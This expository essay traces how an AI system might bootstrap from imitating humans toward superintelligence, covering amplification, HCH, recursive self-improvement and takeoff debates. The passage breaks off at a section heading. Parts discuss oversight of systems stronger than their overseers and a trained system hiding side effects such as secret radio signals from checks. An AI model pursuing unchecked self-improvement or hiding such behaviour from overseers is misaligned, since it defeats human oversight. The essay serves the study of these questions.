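# From imitating humans to superintelligence: how an AI system could build stronger reasoning from its own abilities, and where the line is drawn

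## Background: learning to act like a human, and going further

In artificial intelligence, bootstrapping is a process in which a system uses its existing abilities to work out better answers than it would normally give, trains on those answers, and then repeats the process with its improved abilities. Today these systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They get their first abilities from human writing, so they begin by acting roughly as people do. Some researchers think that bootstrapping, perhaps helped by AI systems that do AI research, could make such a system superintelligent, meaning much better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

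### Learning from human text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", with smaller amounts spread over thousands of other tokens. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that the human writer really put there. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, to make that token a little more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the aim as making this quantity as large as possible:

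$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ denotes the parameters, x is a text from the collection 𝒟, x_t is its t-th token, and x_{<t} is everything before that token. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so confident mistakes get a large penalty. In the example above, the penalty is about 2.5 if the next word is "participants" and about 3.5 if it is "students". It would be nearly 14 for a word the model had given a one-in-a-million chance.

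The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the line "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", it may well continue with more exam questions, since exam questions often come in lists. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early example, used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations written by human annotators. The formula is almost the same, except that the sum now runs only over the tokens of the answer. Both stages are therefore imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the choices in human examples, just as a Go program might learn to predict the next move in recorded games between strong players.

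Training produces what researchers call a policy, the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into what it does or says. A chess player's policy maps a position to a move, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token.

The imitated policy is broad because the training text covers many subjects. Predicting the next word takes some chemistry in a chemistry textbook and some law in a divorce petition. The policy is also crude, partly because the objective rewards likeness to human text, whether or not the text is true. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation, and favour typical answers over rare ones.

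A less obvious cause, and a more important one for what follows, is that a transformer, the network design behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers a hard mathematics problem straight away has to fit all its working into the computation for one or two tokens. The person whose solution it imitates may have spent an afternoon working on scratch paper that never reached the internet. The base model is therefore like a well-read person who must always give the first answer that comes to mind, and some of its weakness should go away if it has room to work through the problem before answering.

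### Trying, checking and learning from the result

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries things and the training program adjusts it towards what scored well. A model might write eight solutions to an algebra problem, for instance, after which training makes the solutions with the right final answer more probable. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the objective as

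$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}_q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[r(o)\right]$$

where q is a question, o is an answer, π_θ is the model's policy and r is the reward. Compare this with the first formula. There, people wrote the text that the model had to match. Here the answer o comes from the model itself, and nothing in the expression ties the highest score to what a person would have written. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) draws the same contrast in words: fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to reproduce prepared answers, while reinforcement learning gives it feedback on how useful or correct its own answer was.

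Training then depends on where the reward r comes from. It can come from a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer, such as a program that compares the model's result with the known solution, or a proof checker that accepts or rejects each line of a proof. For the many tasks that have no such check, developers ask people to rank several answers to the same prompt and train a second network to predict the rankings. That network's score then serves as the reward. Because the network imitates human judgement, it's likely to be least reliable where people cannot tell which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* adds that even the automatic checks usually rely on reference answers from human annotators, which limits how far either method scales.

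Amplification means getting better answers from a policy without changing it, by giving it more time, copies, search or tools. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idea in his essay *Capability amplification*. It starts with a policy A and builds a process that can run any number of agents using A, let them interact, copy them and give them other tools. The whole process is also a policy, A⁺, because it takes in observations and produces actions. A⁺ is better than A but takes far more computation to run.

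The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, includes a riddle that shows the simplest kind of amplification. The riddle asks what is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered directly chose a sugar cube and gave the weak argument that sugar looks dark in coffee. A system that first wrote out its working compared a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Developers now train models to produce such working by default.

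Distillation trains a model to give directly the answers that a slower or larger process produced. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and used them to fine-tune much smaller models, which kept a good part of R1's reasoning ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs a stronger teacher, and so cannot directly push forward the best models. That is right if the teacher has to be another model, but it can also be the same model with amplification. A⁺ is stronger than A by construction, and A can train on what A⁺ produces. Bootstrapping repeats this step. Its success depends on each round of distillation keeping more than a small fraction of what amplification gained, and on those gains surviving the verifier's mistakes.

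### Two routes upward

In bootstrapping, a system's design can stay the same while its training material improves. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from the output of its own search. Recursive self-improvement, in the narrow sense, changes the design. AI systems do the work of AI researchers by writing training code, testing new network designs or laying out better chips. This produces a different, stronger system, which then takes over the work.

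*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares the two routes to cultural and genetic evolution. People have become far more capable over recent history through textbooks and tools, while their genes have barely changed. An AI system can accumulate useful data in the same way, but unlike people it can also access its own "genes", meaning its code and hardware designs, quickly and in detail. The report lists division of labour among many AI systems as a further mechanism. The routes overlap when, for example, a model writes practice problems for its successor, which improves the training material and also does work that a human researcher used to do.

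The two routes are still worth distinguishing because different things can stop them, so success on one is weak evidence about the other. A model that trains on its own answers needs a way to tell good answers from bad. Genewein and colleagues think one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement is a shortage of evaluation signals that grow as fast as the systems do. AI systems that do AI research need such signals too, but they also need computing power for their experiments and have to wait for the results, however fast they think.

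Popular accounts tend to confuse learning through self-play with recursive self-improvement. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates the idea of a machine that rewrites itself with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human games and played itself millions of times. But AlphaGo Zero improved through a learning procedure that people had designed, and it never changed its own code. The same article includes a remark that fits recursive self-improvement much better, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

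### Turing's child and Good's machine

Early forms of both routes appeared long before language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asked how a machine could be made to converse like an adult. Writing the program by hand seemed hopeless to him, since he estimated that about sixty people working at his own pace of about a thousand digits a day would need fifty years. He proposed building a "child machine" with little built into it and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Rewards would make the behaviour that preceded them more likely to recur, and punishments would make it less likely.

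Turing also saw the limit of teaching by reward and punishment. If these are the only channel, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a machine that had to learn a poem by guessing would need a great many corrections. It needs language as well. Modern training similarly uses both. Human text supplies a target at every token, and rewards come later, often only one for a whole answer.

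In the same pages, Turing compared minds with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above that size the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical, and in these one idea may set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

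If each idea leads on average to k further ideas, one idea produces 1 + k + k² + … ideas in total, including itself. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and it has no limit once k reaches 1. The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement if k is the size of each gain relative to the one before it, so a system can improve itself and still have its gains shrink toward zero when k is below 1.

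The statistician I. J. Good combined the child machine with the idea of machines that design machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. People would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In a widely cited later version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

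Good's argument is sound up to the claim that the machine would design better machines than people can, but it does not establish that an intelligence explosion would follow. Good did not show that each design would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, or that later designs would not get harder to find. He also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone, without showing how to get there from ordinary human ability. He only guessed that if a machine of ordinary intellect were possible, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce ultraintelligence. His dates were also wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. But he did expect a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly through reinforcement, which fairly describes the systems that were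 later built.

### Above which humans?

Good measured his machine against the cleverest person alive. Other writers use lower bars under similar names, and a good deal of disagreement about "human-level" AI comes down to this. Genewein and colleagues mean the median person when they speak of human-level general intelligence. One can also ask for the level of a trained expert in each field, or for the level of the best person in each, which is a far harder standard. (Their own bar for superintelligence is higher still: large, well-organised groups of experts.)

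"Human-level" mathematics can mean very different levels of skill. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which earned a gold-medal score. That is far beyond the median adult and on a level with the strongest young contestants, but it doesn't mean the models match the best research mathematicians.

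The usual definitions of superintelligence require superiority across nearly all mental tasks, so systems that excel in only one area don't qualify. AlphaGo beat the best Go players but could do nothing else, and AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. General systems are uneven too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because the same system may do well on a difficult test and fail at something basic. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that the first system to match the median person on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them, so there may never be a time when AI is simply equal to people.

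As of December 2026, the abilities of the strongest models are very uneven. They settle open problems in mathematics, and they have translated a half-million-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, yet Genewein and colleagues still find them not general enough to count as human-level across the board. The remaining questions are what enables a system to progress from imitation to better reasoning, and at what point it becomes superintelligent.

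## Theory: how a weak reasoner could build a stronger one

### A weak overseer with more time

Paul Christiano set out an early version of the argument in December 2014, some years before large language models. He considered an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Such an agent is only as good as its ratings, but Christiano argued that the overseer can be less intelligent than the agent if it has more time to think. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can judge the quick actions of a slightly smarter one, which can then think for a long time and oversee the next. This repeats until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits how intelligent the agents can be.

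He called this bootstrapping and described it with a human overseer named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. An action's rating is whatever Hugh would say if asked to rate it, and Hugh may consult Arthur before he answers. Arthur also aims for high ratings from Hugh when he gives this help, and Hugh can consult him about those ratings too. Nobody has to write out this regress in advance. The training program collects Hugh's actual ratings of some of Arthur's actions and trains a model on them. Early on, Arthur knows little, so Hugh judges mostly alone. As Arthur improves, the two of them together become a better judge, so Arthur's later training data come from a smarter source than his earlier data did.

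The argument relies on what researchers now call the generation–verification gap, the amount by which a system is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. For example, many people can follow a proof line by line that they could never have found. Without this gap, extra thinking time may only make the overseer more confident in a bad rating. The 2014 argument assumes that the gap exists at every level of ability.

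### Salt, sugar and the amplified policy

Two years later, in *Capability amplification*, Christiano showed with an example how a policy A becomes its amplified version A⁺. A question-answering system gets the question "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" and replies that it doesn't know. A person then has twenty seconds to find a better answer with the system's help. The person asks how to quantify solubility, and the system replies that one measures how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. It gives 360 grams per litre for salt and 2 kilograms per litre for sugar. The person divides the second figure by the first, gets about 5.6, and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. For a question Q, A⁺(Q) is defined as the answer this process has reached when the time runs out.

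A supplied every fact in that answer but couldn't combine them. The person made the plan, chose the questions and did the final comparison. The example shows that a policy can contain an answer it is unable to give, but the procedure also relies on a good deal of human skill that is easy to overlook. To improve on its own, a language model would have to supply the plan as well.

Christiano then sketched more elaborate procedures. In the simplest, one copy of A writes a hint and a second copy reads it before acting, so the pair has twice as long to think. In a more powerful version, a leading copy can create and question other copies, which can then create copies of their own. In the most general version, the copies share an external memory and can run programs on it. Their messages can include pointers (addresses of stored data or of other copies), so a copy can pass on a large body of work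 without having read all of it. As an example, he gave A⁺ a full day to do what A does in one second, which is 86,400 times as long.

### Reachable policies and obstructions

To say how far repeated amplification can go, Christiano fixed a class 𝒜 of policies that are cheap enough to run, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. He wrote A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is then reachable from A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜

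$$A = B_0,\; B_1,\; \dots,\; B_n = C \qquad \text{with} \qquad B_i^{+} \succeq B_{i+1} \text{ for every } i.$$

Amplifying any policy in the chain gives a policy at least as good as the next one. The amplified policies are usually too slow to belong to 𝒜, so each link in the chain represents one round of amplification and distillation. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

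An obstruction is a way of dividing 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗 so that amplification never crosses from one to the other:

$$P^{+} \not\succeq R \qquad \text{for all } P \in \mathcal{L},\; R \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Whenever a policy is unreachable, an obstruction explains why. Suppose that C is not reachable from A. Let 𝓛 contain A and every policy reachable from A, and let 𝓗 contain all other policies, including C. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gave something as good as a policy in 𝓗, that second policy would be reachable from A and so would belong in 𝓛. A researcher can therefore work on the problem from both sides, by looking for better amplification procedures and for obstructions that no procedure of a given kind can overcome.

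Christiano proved that there is an obstruction in one artificial case. A person's brain contains a random function f, which turns any string of 0s and 1s into a single bit. The only way to find the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, at one bit per second, and ask. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds, and 𝓛 contains every policy that someone could carry out knowing only the values of f for strings of up to N bits. Anyone with those values can play all the parts in amplifying a policy from 𝓛, including the person's part, because the person never has time to hear a longer string. The amplified policy therefore stays in 𝓛. Because f is random, those values give no information about its value for a string of N + 1 bits, so amplification that starts from a policy in 𝓛 can't produce one that depends on such a value, however many rounds it runs.

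If f is only noise, the loss is harmless, because other random bits would work just as well. Christiano worried about the case where f represents know-how, such as skill at making predictions, that people can apply only to material too long to take in within the time limit. A system with that know-how might outcompete every system that amplification can reach. The proof doesn't show whether real human knowledge has this form.

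The definitions have gaps too. In a comment on *Capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that Christiano's wording, in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before, also allows policies that are merely incomparable with it, as when one is better at chess and the other at medicine. The formula above uses the stricter condition that Shah proposed. Another commenter noticed that a worse policy may amplify better than a good one, so the best route to a strong policy could include a step to a worse one. No rule is known for choosing that step.

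### People consulting copies of themselves

Suppose the rounds of amplification never stop. Let H stand for what a human can do in the allotted time with ordinary tools. The first amplified policy, ∅⁺, uses only H. The second, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺, so it too is built only from H. The same substitution works at every later stage, so each policy is an arrangement of copies of H, and the number of copies grows exponentially. According to Christiano, the sequence converges under some simple assumptions to a limit Ω. No computer could calculate Ω exactly, but it is the upper limit of the method, because no number of rounds can produce a policy that does something Ω can't.

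This limit is very similar to HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Christiano (2018) defined in an article of that name. The definition again uses Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Such a tower makes no progress if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. A sensible Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. Asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would be enough, and give each one to a different copy. Those copies split their lemmas further, until one of them gets a statement he can prove outright and passes the proof back up. Even then, more than one system may fit the definition. One commenter imagined an answer so persuasive that every Hugh who receives it repeats it word for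 word, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH has several solutions if the chain of questions doesn't eventually end, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

Real systems could only approximate HCH. One version uses a prediction algorithm P to predict what a human would say after consulting that same predictor. By construction, this version can't be more capable than P. Christiano suspected that it would probably fall short of P's full ability, and that a version based on reinforcement learning probably would not. In both versions, unlimited consultation helps little unless the underlying algorithm can learn from the answers.

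### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a small working version, called iterated amplification. It has an expert H and a model X that starts out answering at random. H receives a question, asks X a useful subquestion, and repeats this a fixed number of times before combining X's answers. X then trains to predict the combined answer directly. To reduce H's work, another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this model produces X's training data.

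At first X's replies are useless, so H correctly answers only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy these answers. Once X can answer easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into parts for X, and X learns to copy those answers next. At each stage, X is learning to match what H can do with the help of several copies of X.

The researchers tried this on five algorithmic puzzles. One of them gives X a rule σ for shuffling up to 64 items and asks where item x ends up after a certain number of shuffles. H splits the question by halving:

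$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

To find where an item is after 32 shuffles, H asks where it is after 16, then where an item starting there would be after 16 more. H can look up the result of a single shuffle. In the other puzzles, X had to work out the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions, add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, find which tree in a forest a point belongs to, and find the length of the shortest route through a network of 64 points and 128 links.

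X learned all five. Christiano and colleagues compared it with a model that learned directly from correct answers. Iterated amplification took modestly more training steps at worst and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert, depending on the puzzle, because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

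Errors could have accumulated with depth, because an answer about 32 shuffles requires two correct answers about 16. If X were right 99% of the time at one depth and its errors were independent, the combined answer would be right about 98% of the time at the next depth, and only about 73% of the time after five doublings. Christiano and colleagues saw a small loss of accuracy at each depth, but X still learned to solve the deep questions. This is evidence that a model can train on its own amplified answers without its accuracy collapsing, at least on well-structured problems.

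The puzzle results don't show how well people can split up messy tasks, because the "expert" in every puzzle was a short program that already contained the right way to divide the question. The researchers acknowledged this, and for real tasks they argued by analogy with organisations, which often do much better than individuals even though, unlike copies of a model, they have office politics and conflicting incentives. Nor do the copies need to cooperate efficiently, since if ten of them together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, a person could ask separate copies about costs, likely passengers and risks, and then weigh up the replies. AlphaGo Zero is a working analogue of the whole loop, but the rules of Go settle who has won, whereas here the only standard is the way H puts the answers together.

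### A textbook on general relativity

*Capability amplification* includes a much harder test. Suppose H is a person who has never encountered calculus and works for one day, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Learning the theory takes years of mathematics, so perhaps no copy of H can understand it in a day. The understanding would have to be spread across many copies who don't individually grasp the subject but must together choose individual sentences that explain it correctly. In 2016, Christiano said only that this sounds like a hard problem.

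A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* later asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed that this was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, though he said that most people are less optimistic. Ten such levels come to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, so labour isn't the bottleneck. But nobody in the arrangement can keep an idea in mind overnight, and the same reader objected that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

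Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for writing about the dangers of superintelligence, made the same point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined agents who start the day knowing arithmetic and understand algebra by the end of it, and asked how a system of such agents would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone without calculus to build anything with it. The only way he could see was for the agents to carry out the steps of some other intelligent program without understanding them, much as an immortal dog might learn to work the levers of a computer. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols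 without understanding the language.

A blind bureaucracy would be capable enough, but somebody first has to find the program it runs, and people without calculus have no obvious way to do this except a hopelessly long search. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned about safety. If none of the members understands what the whole system is doing, they can't steer it, however good their intentions. Christiano accepted that harmless parts can add up to a harmful system, and said he planned to combine them only in ways that improve ability without introducing dangerous optimization. He thought the remaining disagreement came from how far mental work can be broken into pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

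Yudkowsky also doubted that repetition would keep producing gains. A Go-playing network might make somewhat better moves if it computes for longer, but only up to a point. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, let it run for 200 more, and repeat. The result would approach whatever moves the original network eventually settles on, because no outside signal shows whether the moves are getting better. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a serious objection because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky could believe that of a civilisation of long-lived people like Christiano, but he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

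Yudkowsky also objected that copying someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. A program would need more skill to play Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that no scholar could tell the difference than it would need to beat him. He concluded that a system would already have to be superintelligent to imitate a human perfectly, which defeats the purpose of starting with imitation. Imperfect imitation is easier, but the copy may have properties that the human lacks. For instance, training can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube without ruling out that it also sends hidden radio signals. Christiano also agreed with this objection and did not rely on perfect copies. He hoped that an amplified overseer, smarter than the system it supervises and able to look inside it, could catch such side effects, though he granted that this would be hard.

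Current language models support part of what Yudkowsky said here, since they are superhuman in some respects but still imitate any particular person poorly. They also suggest that the difficulty of perfect imitation need not prevent bootstrapping, which only requires a policy good enough to benefit from more time and help.

### What has a proof and what is an assumption

The firmest results are about ideal systems. A simple induction reduces every round to copies of H, and the obstruction from the random function f is a theorem about an imaginary person. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) measured the power of several such schemes by the class of problems they can solve. He treated the human as a polynomial-time procedure, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. He proved that HCH without pointers can solve everything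 in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take far more time. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised this to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Versions with pointers can solve even larger classes of problems.

In the ideal case, a limited reasoner that consults copies of itself can provably go far beyond what it can do alone. The proof assumes that the reasoner follows its instructions without error and that the system is trained to perfection. Reaching this ideal would also take more computation than anyone could have, because EXP contains problems that take exponential time by any method. A real system would have to stop well short of the ideal, and the theorems don't establish how capable it would be at that point.

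The other steps have weaker support. Christiano stated the convergence to Ω without proving it. He cited the success of human organisations as evidence that real questions split into manageable pieces. The 2018 puzzles showed that distillation can keep up with amplification in a few simple domains, but that it could do so elsewhere was an assumption. The claim that people with enough time would reach good answers to nearly everything was also an assumption.

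Shah's comment on *Capability amplification* explains why the starting point matters. If someone could turn any weak policy into a stronger one using little time and computing power, they could begin with a neural network whose weights are random and repeat the step until it solved the whole problem. Starting with a weak policy would then give no advantage. Nobody has such an all-purpose step, so the improvement has to come from somewhere else. Shah pointed to large amounts of time and computing power, and to starting from a much stronger policy, such as a human who works on short inputs. The 2018 experiments fit this well, since X began with random answers but H supplied the competence from the first round on.

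### Is human reasoning a sufficient seed?

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked whether humans have reached the level of reasoning from which everything else is within reach, if such a level exists. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) calls a learning machine universal if it can improve itself without limit. This is a stronger condition than being able to build an equal. People might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without any of them getting beyond the human level.

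Hall took the case against universality seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work. Early programs designed to extend their own abilities, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, looked promising but then stopped making progress. So many attempts ended this way that researchers came to speak of the "bootstrap fallacy". A more general argument for limits is that a system learns quickly only if it starts with strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions restrict what it can learn.

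On the other side, Hall thought that something important must separate modern humans from the Neanderthals, whose technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. But he found an argument about science most convincing. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may get stuck in one way of thinking. The scientific community isn't limited in the same ways, since others can drop assumptions that one scientist would never give up. Hall concluded that the community is universal, while the average individual may fall just short. If so, a sped-up AI of average human intelligence might only get through a great deal of work, while one with the ability of a research scientist might go on to improve itself.

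Hall's conclusion is stronger than his evidence, because a few centuries of progress by a growing number of scientists can't show that progress has no ceiling. His point about communities is still useful for bootstrapping. A thousand copies of the same model can divide the work, but they have the same blind spots and may lack the mavericks on whom Hall's argument depends. His forecast that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers was less successful.

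The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is much more confident about individuals. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his reasoning from *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that brains, like computers, can carry out any computation given enough memory and time, and that people can add both with pencil and paper or machines. If another being could understand things that humans never could, even with such aids, part of the world would be inexplicable, and Deutsch equates believing this with believing in the supernatural. He concludes that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He guesses that this ability arrived in "one jump to universality" and that an AI will have to make the same jump. The AI could then explain the same things as a person, however much faster it was. Because imitation improves by degrees, he thinks a chatbot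 that gets better at imitating humans gets no closer to making that jump.

The argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding something. One reader of the post objected that a person with an endless notebook could follow the rules for a vast calculation without being able to say anything about what the result means. Human memory and working life are also finite, so a theory that takes a thousand years to learn is in practice beyond everyone. Deutsch could reply that technology may extend both, but then the reasoner with universal range is a person plus equipment that doesn't exist yet.

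In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Deutsch with a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch maintained that, brain damage aside, such people could learn quantum computing if they acquired the right culture and wanted to, because they lack knowledge, not hardware. Patel then mentioned that identical twins raised in different families still have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of the twins might lead adults to treat them alike. That is possible, but unknown causes could explain almost any result, which makes his theory hard to test.

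Deutsch's claim about chatbots looks less plausible now that models that began as imitators settle open problems in mathematics. They also needed reinforcement learning, though, so one could still argue that imitation alone was not enough. Deutsch himself applies a different standard. *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, in The Decoder, quotes him as saying that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations, and that AGI (artificial general intelligence) therefore cannot be tested like a piece of software.

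Christiano's version of universality is narrower and more exact. He wanted to know whether a team of people, or a debate between AI systems with a human judge, could know everything that some other computation knows. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, called this ascription universality, because one must first ascribe beliefs to the computation. From a chess program's move, for example, one might infer that it expects Black to win a certain line. Write 𝔼¹ for the expectations of the team, 𝔼² for those of the computation, and 𝔼 for those of an outside judge. The team dominates the computation, from the judge's point of view, if

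$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. If the team puts the chance of rain at 70% and the computation puts it at 40%, for instance, the judge expects rain with a probability of 70%. The other forecast adds nothing, since the team has already taken into account whatever was useful in it. A method of building such teams is universal if it can do this for every computation, with a team only slightly more powerful than the computation itself.

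The hard cases are methods that work for no reason anyone can see. Suppose a computer searches through millions of programs for one that has predicted the stock market well, and uses it to predict tomorrow's prices. If the winning program deduces its predictions from ordinary premises, the team can test those premises on the same data and follow the deductions. But the program might fill in a huge table of numbers according to a strange mathematical rule. The team would then have to discover what the numbers refer to, and there may be no understandable argument for why the rule works.

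Self-improvement worried Christiano less. If one reasoning process designs another, it presumably has grounds for trusting the new one, and a team that knows everything the designer knows will have the same grounds. But this argument holds only if the designer reasoned its way to the new design. AI researchers often find out what works by trying it, and a system that improved itself the same way would bring back the problem of opaque methods. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and he did not prove that HCH satisfies it. He thought none of his suggestions for practical systems would be universal without some additional mechanism.

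### Would the crossing be sudden?

Turing's comparison with an atomic pile suggests that a system's behaviour may change abruptly at a critical size. Yudkowsky expects something similar from AI, partly because of human history. In a conversation published by Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth trends, and that people imagine a smooth curve mainly when they don't know the details. Human ancestors crossed a threshold when they acquired language or culture, and he concluded that the history of AI will probably have strange thresholds of its own. He added that AI has an advantage brains never had, because people can run more and more of it and join the parts together.

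Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling until he looked at the specifics. He argued that culture made such a sharp difference because human ancestors had nobody to learn it from. If another intelligent species had already existed, they could have picked up its culture bit by bit and developed more gradually. AI systems now learn from an existing civilisation in this way, and at every stage people can do whatever the systems still can't. A model that writes good code but plans badly is already useful to a programmer who plans well, so its abilities have an effect long before they are complete.

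Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps, but he expected businesses where people do most of the work and AI does one added task to make money without changing much else, until a system arrived that no longer needed people. Ngo asked why AI would happen to stall in the narrow range between ordinary people and great scientists, who have nearly the same brains. Yudkowsky replied that systems without general intelligence would probably stall below that whole range. He conceded that the range is somewhat wider than he used to think, since Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional strength to beating the world's best players.

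Events since 2021 fit Ngo's account better in one respect: language models became useful for programming and research while they still had obvious gaps, which people worked around. This is only limited evidence against Yudkowsky, because his threshold comes when the last important gap closes, and both accounts predict a long period of people and machines working together before then. The smoothing Ngo describes also weakens as machines take over more of the work. If people do half of the work in a research project, removing the need for them can at most double its speed, assuming the machines' half takes as long as before. But closing the final gap could make the project many times faster if people do only a small part of the work and cause nearly all of the delay.

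## Mathematical analysis: when a learner can outdo its examples

It seems obvious that a system trained to copy people can't become better than the people it copies. There is even a short proof, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give before showing how to get around it. Suppose that k experts write the training examples, each equally likely to answer any question x, and that expert i gives answer y with probability f_i(y|x). A learner with unlimited data that fits these examples perfectly ends up with the experts' average:

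$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Let R(f) be the average score of a policy f. Averaging the probabilities also averages the scores, so

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

The imitator therefore does exactly as well as the average expert it learned from, and never better than the best one. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for a model that scores higher than every expert behind its data. The proof rules out transcendence only under two conditions, neither of which has to hold in practice: the model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned, and every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

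### Errors that cancel out

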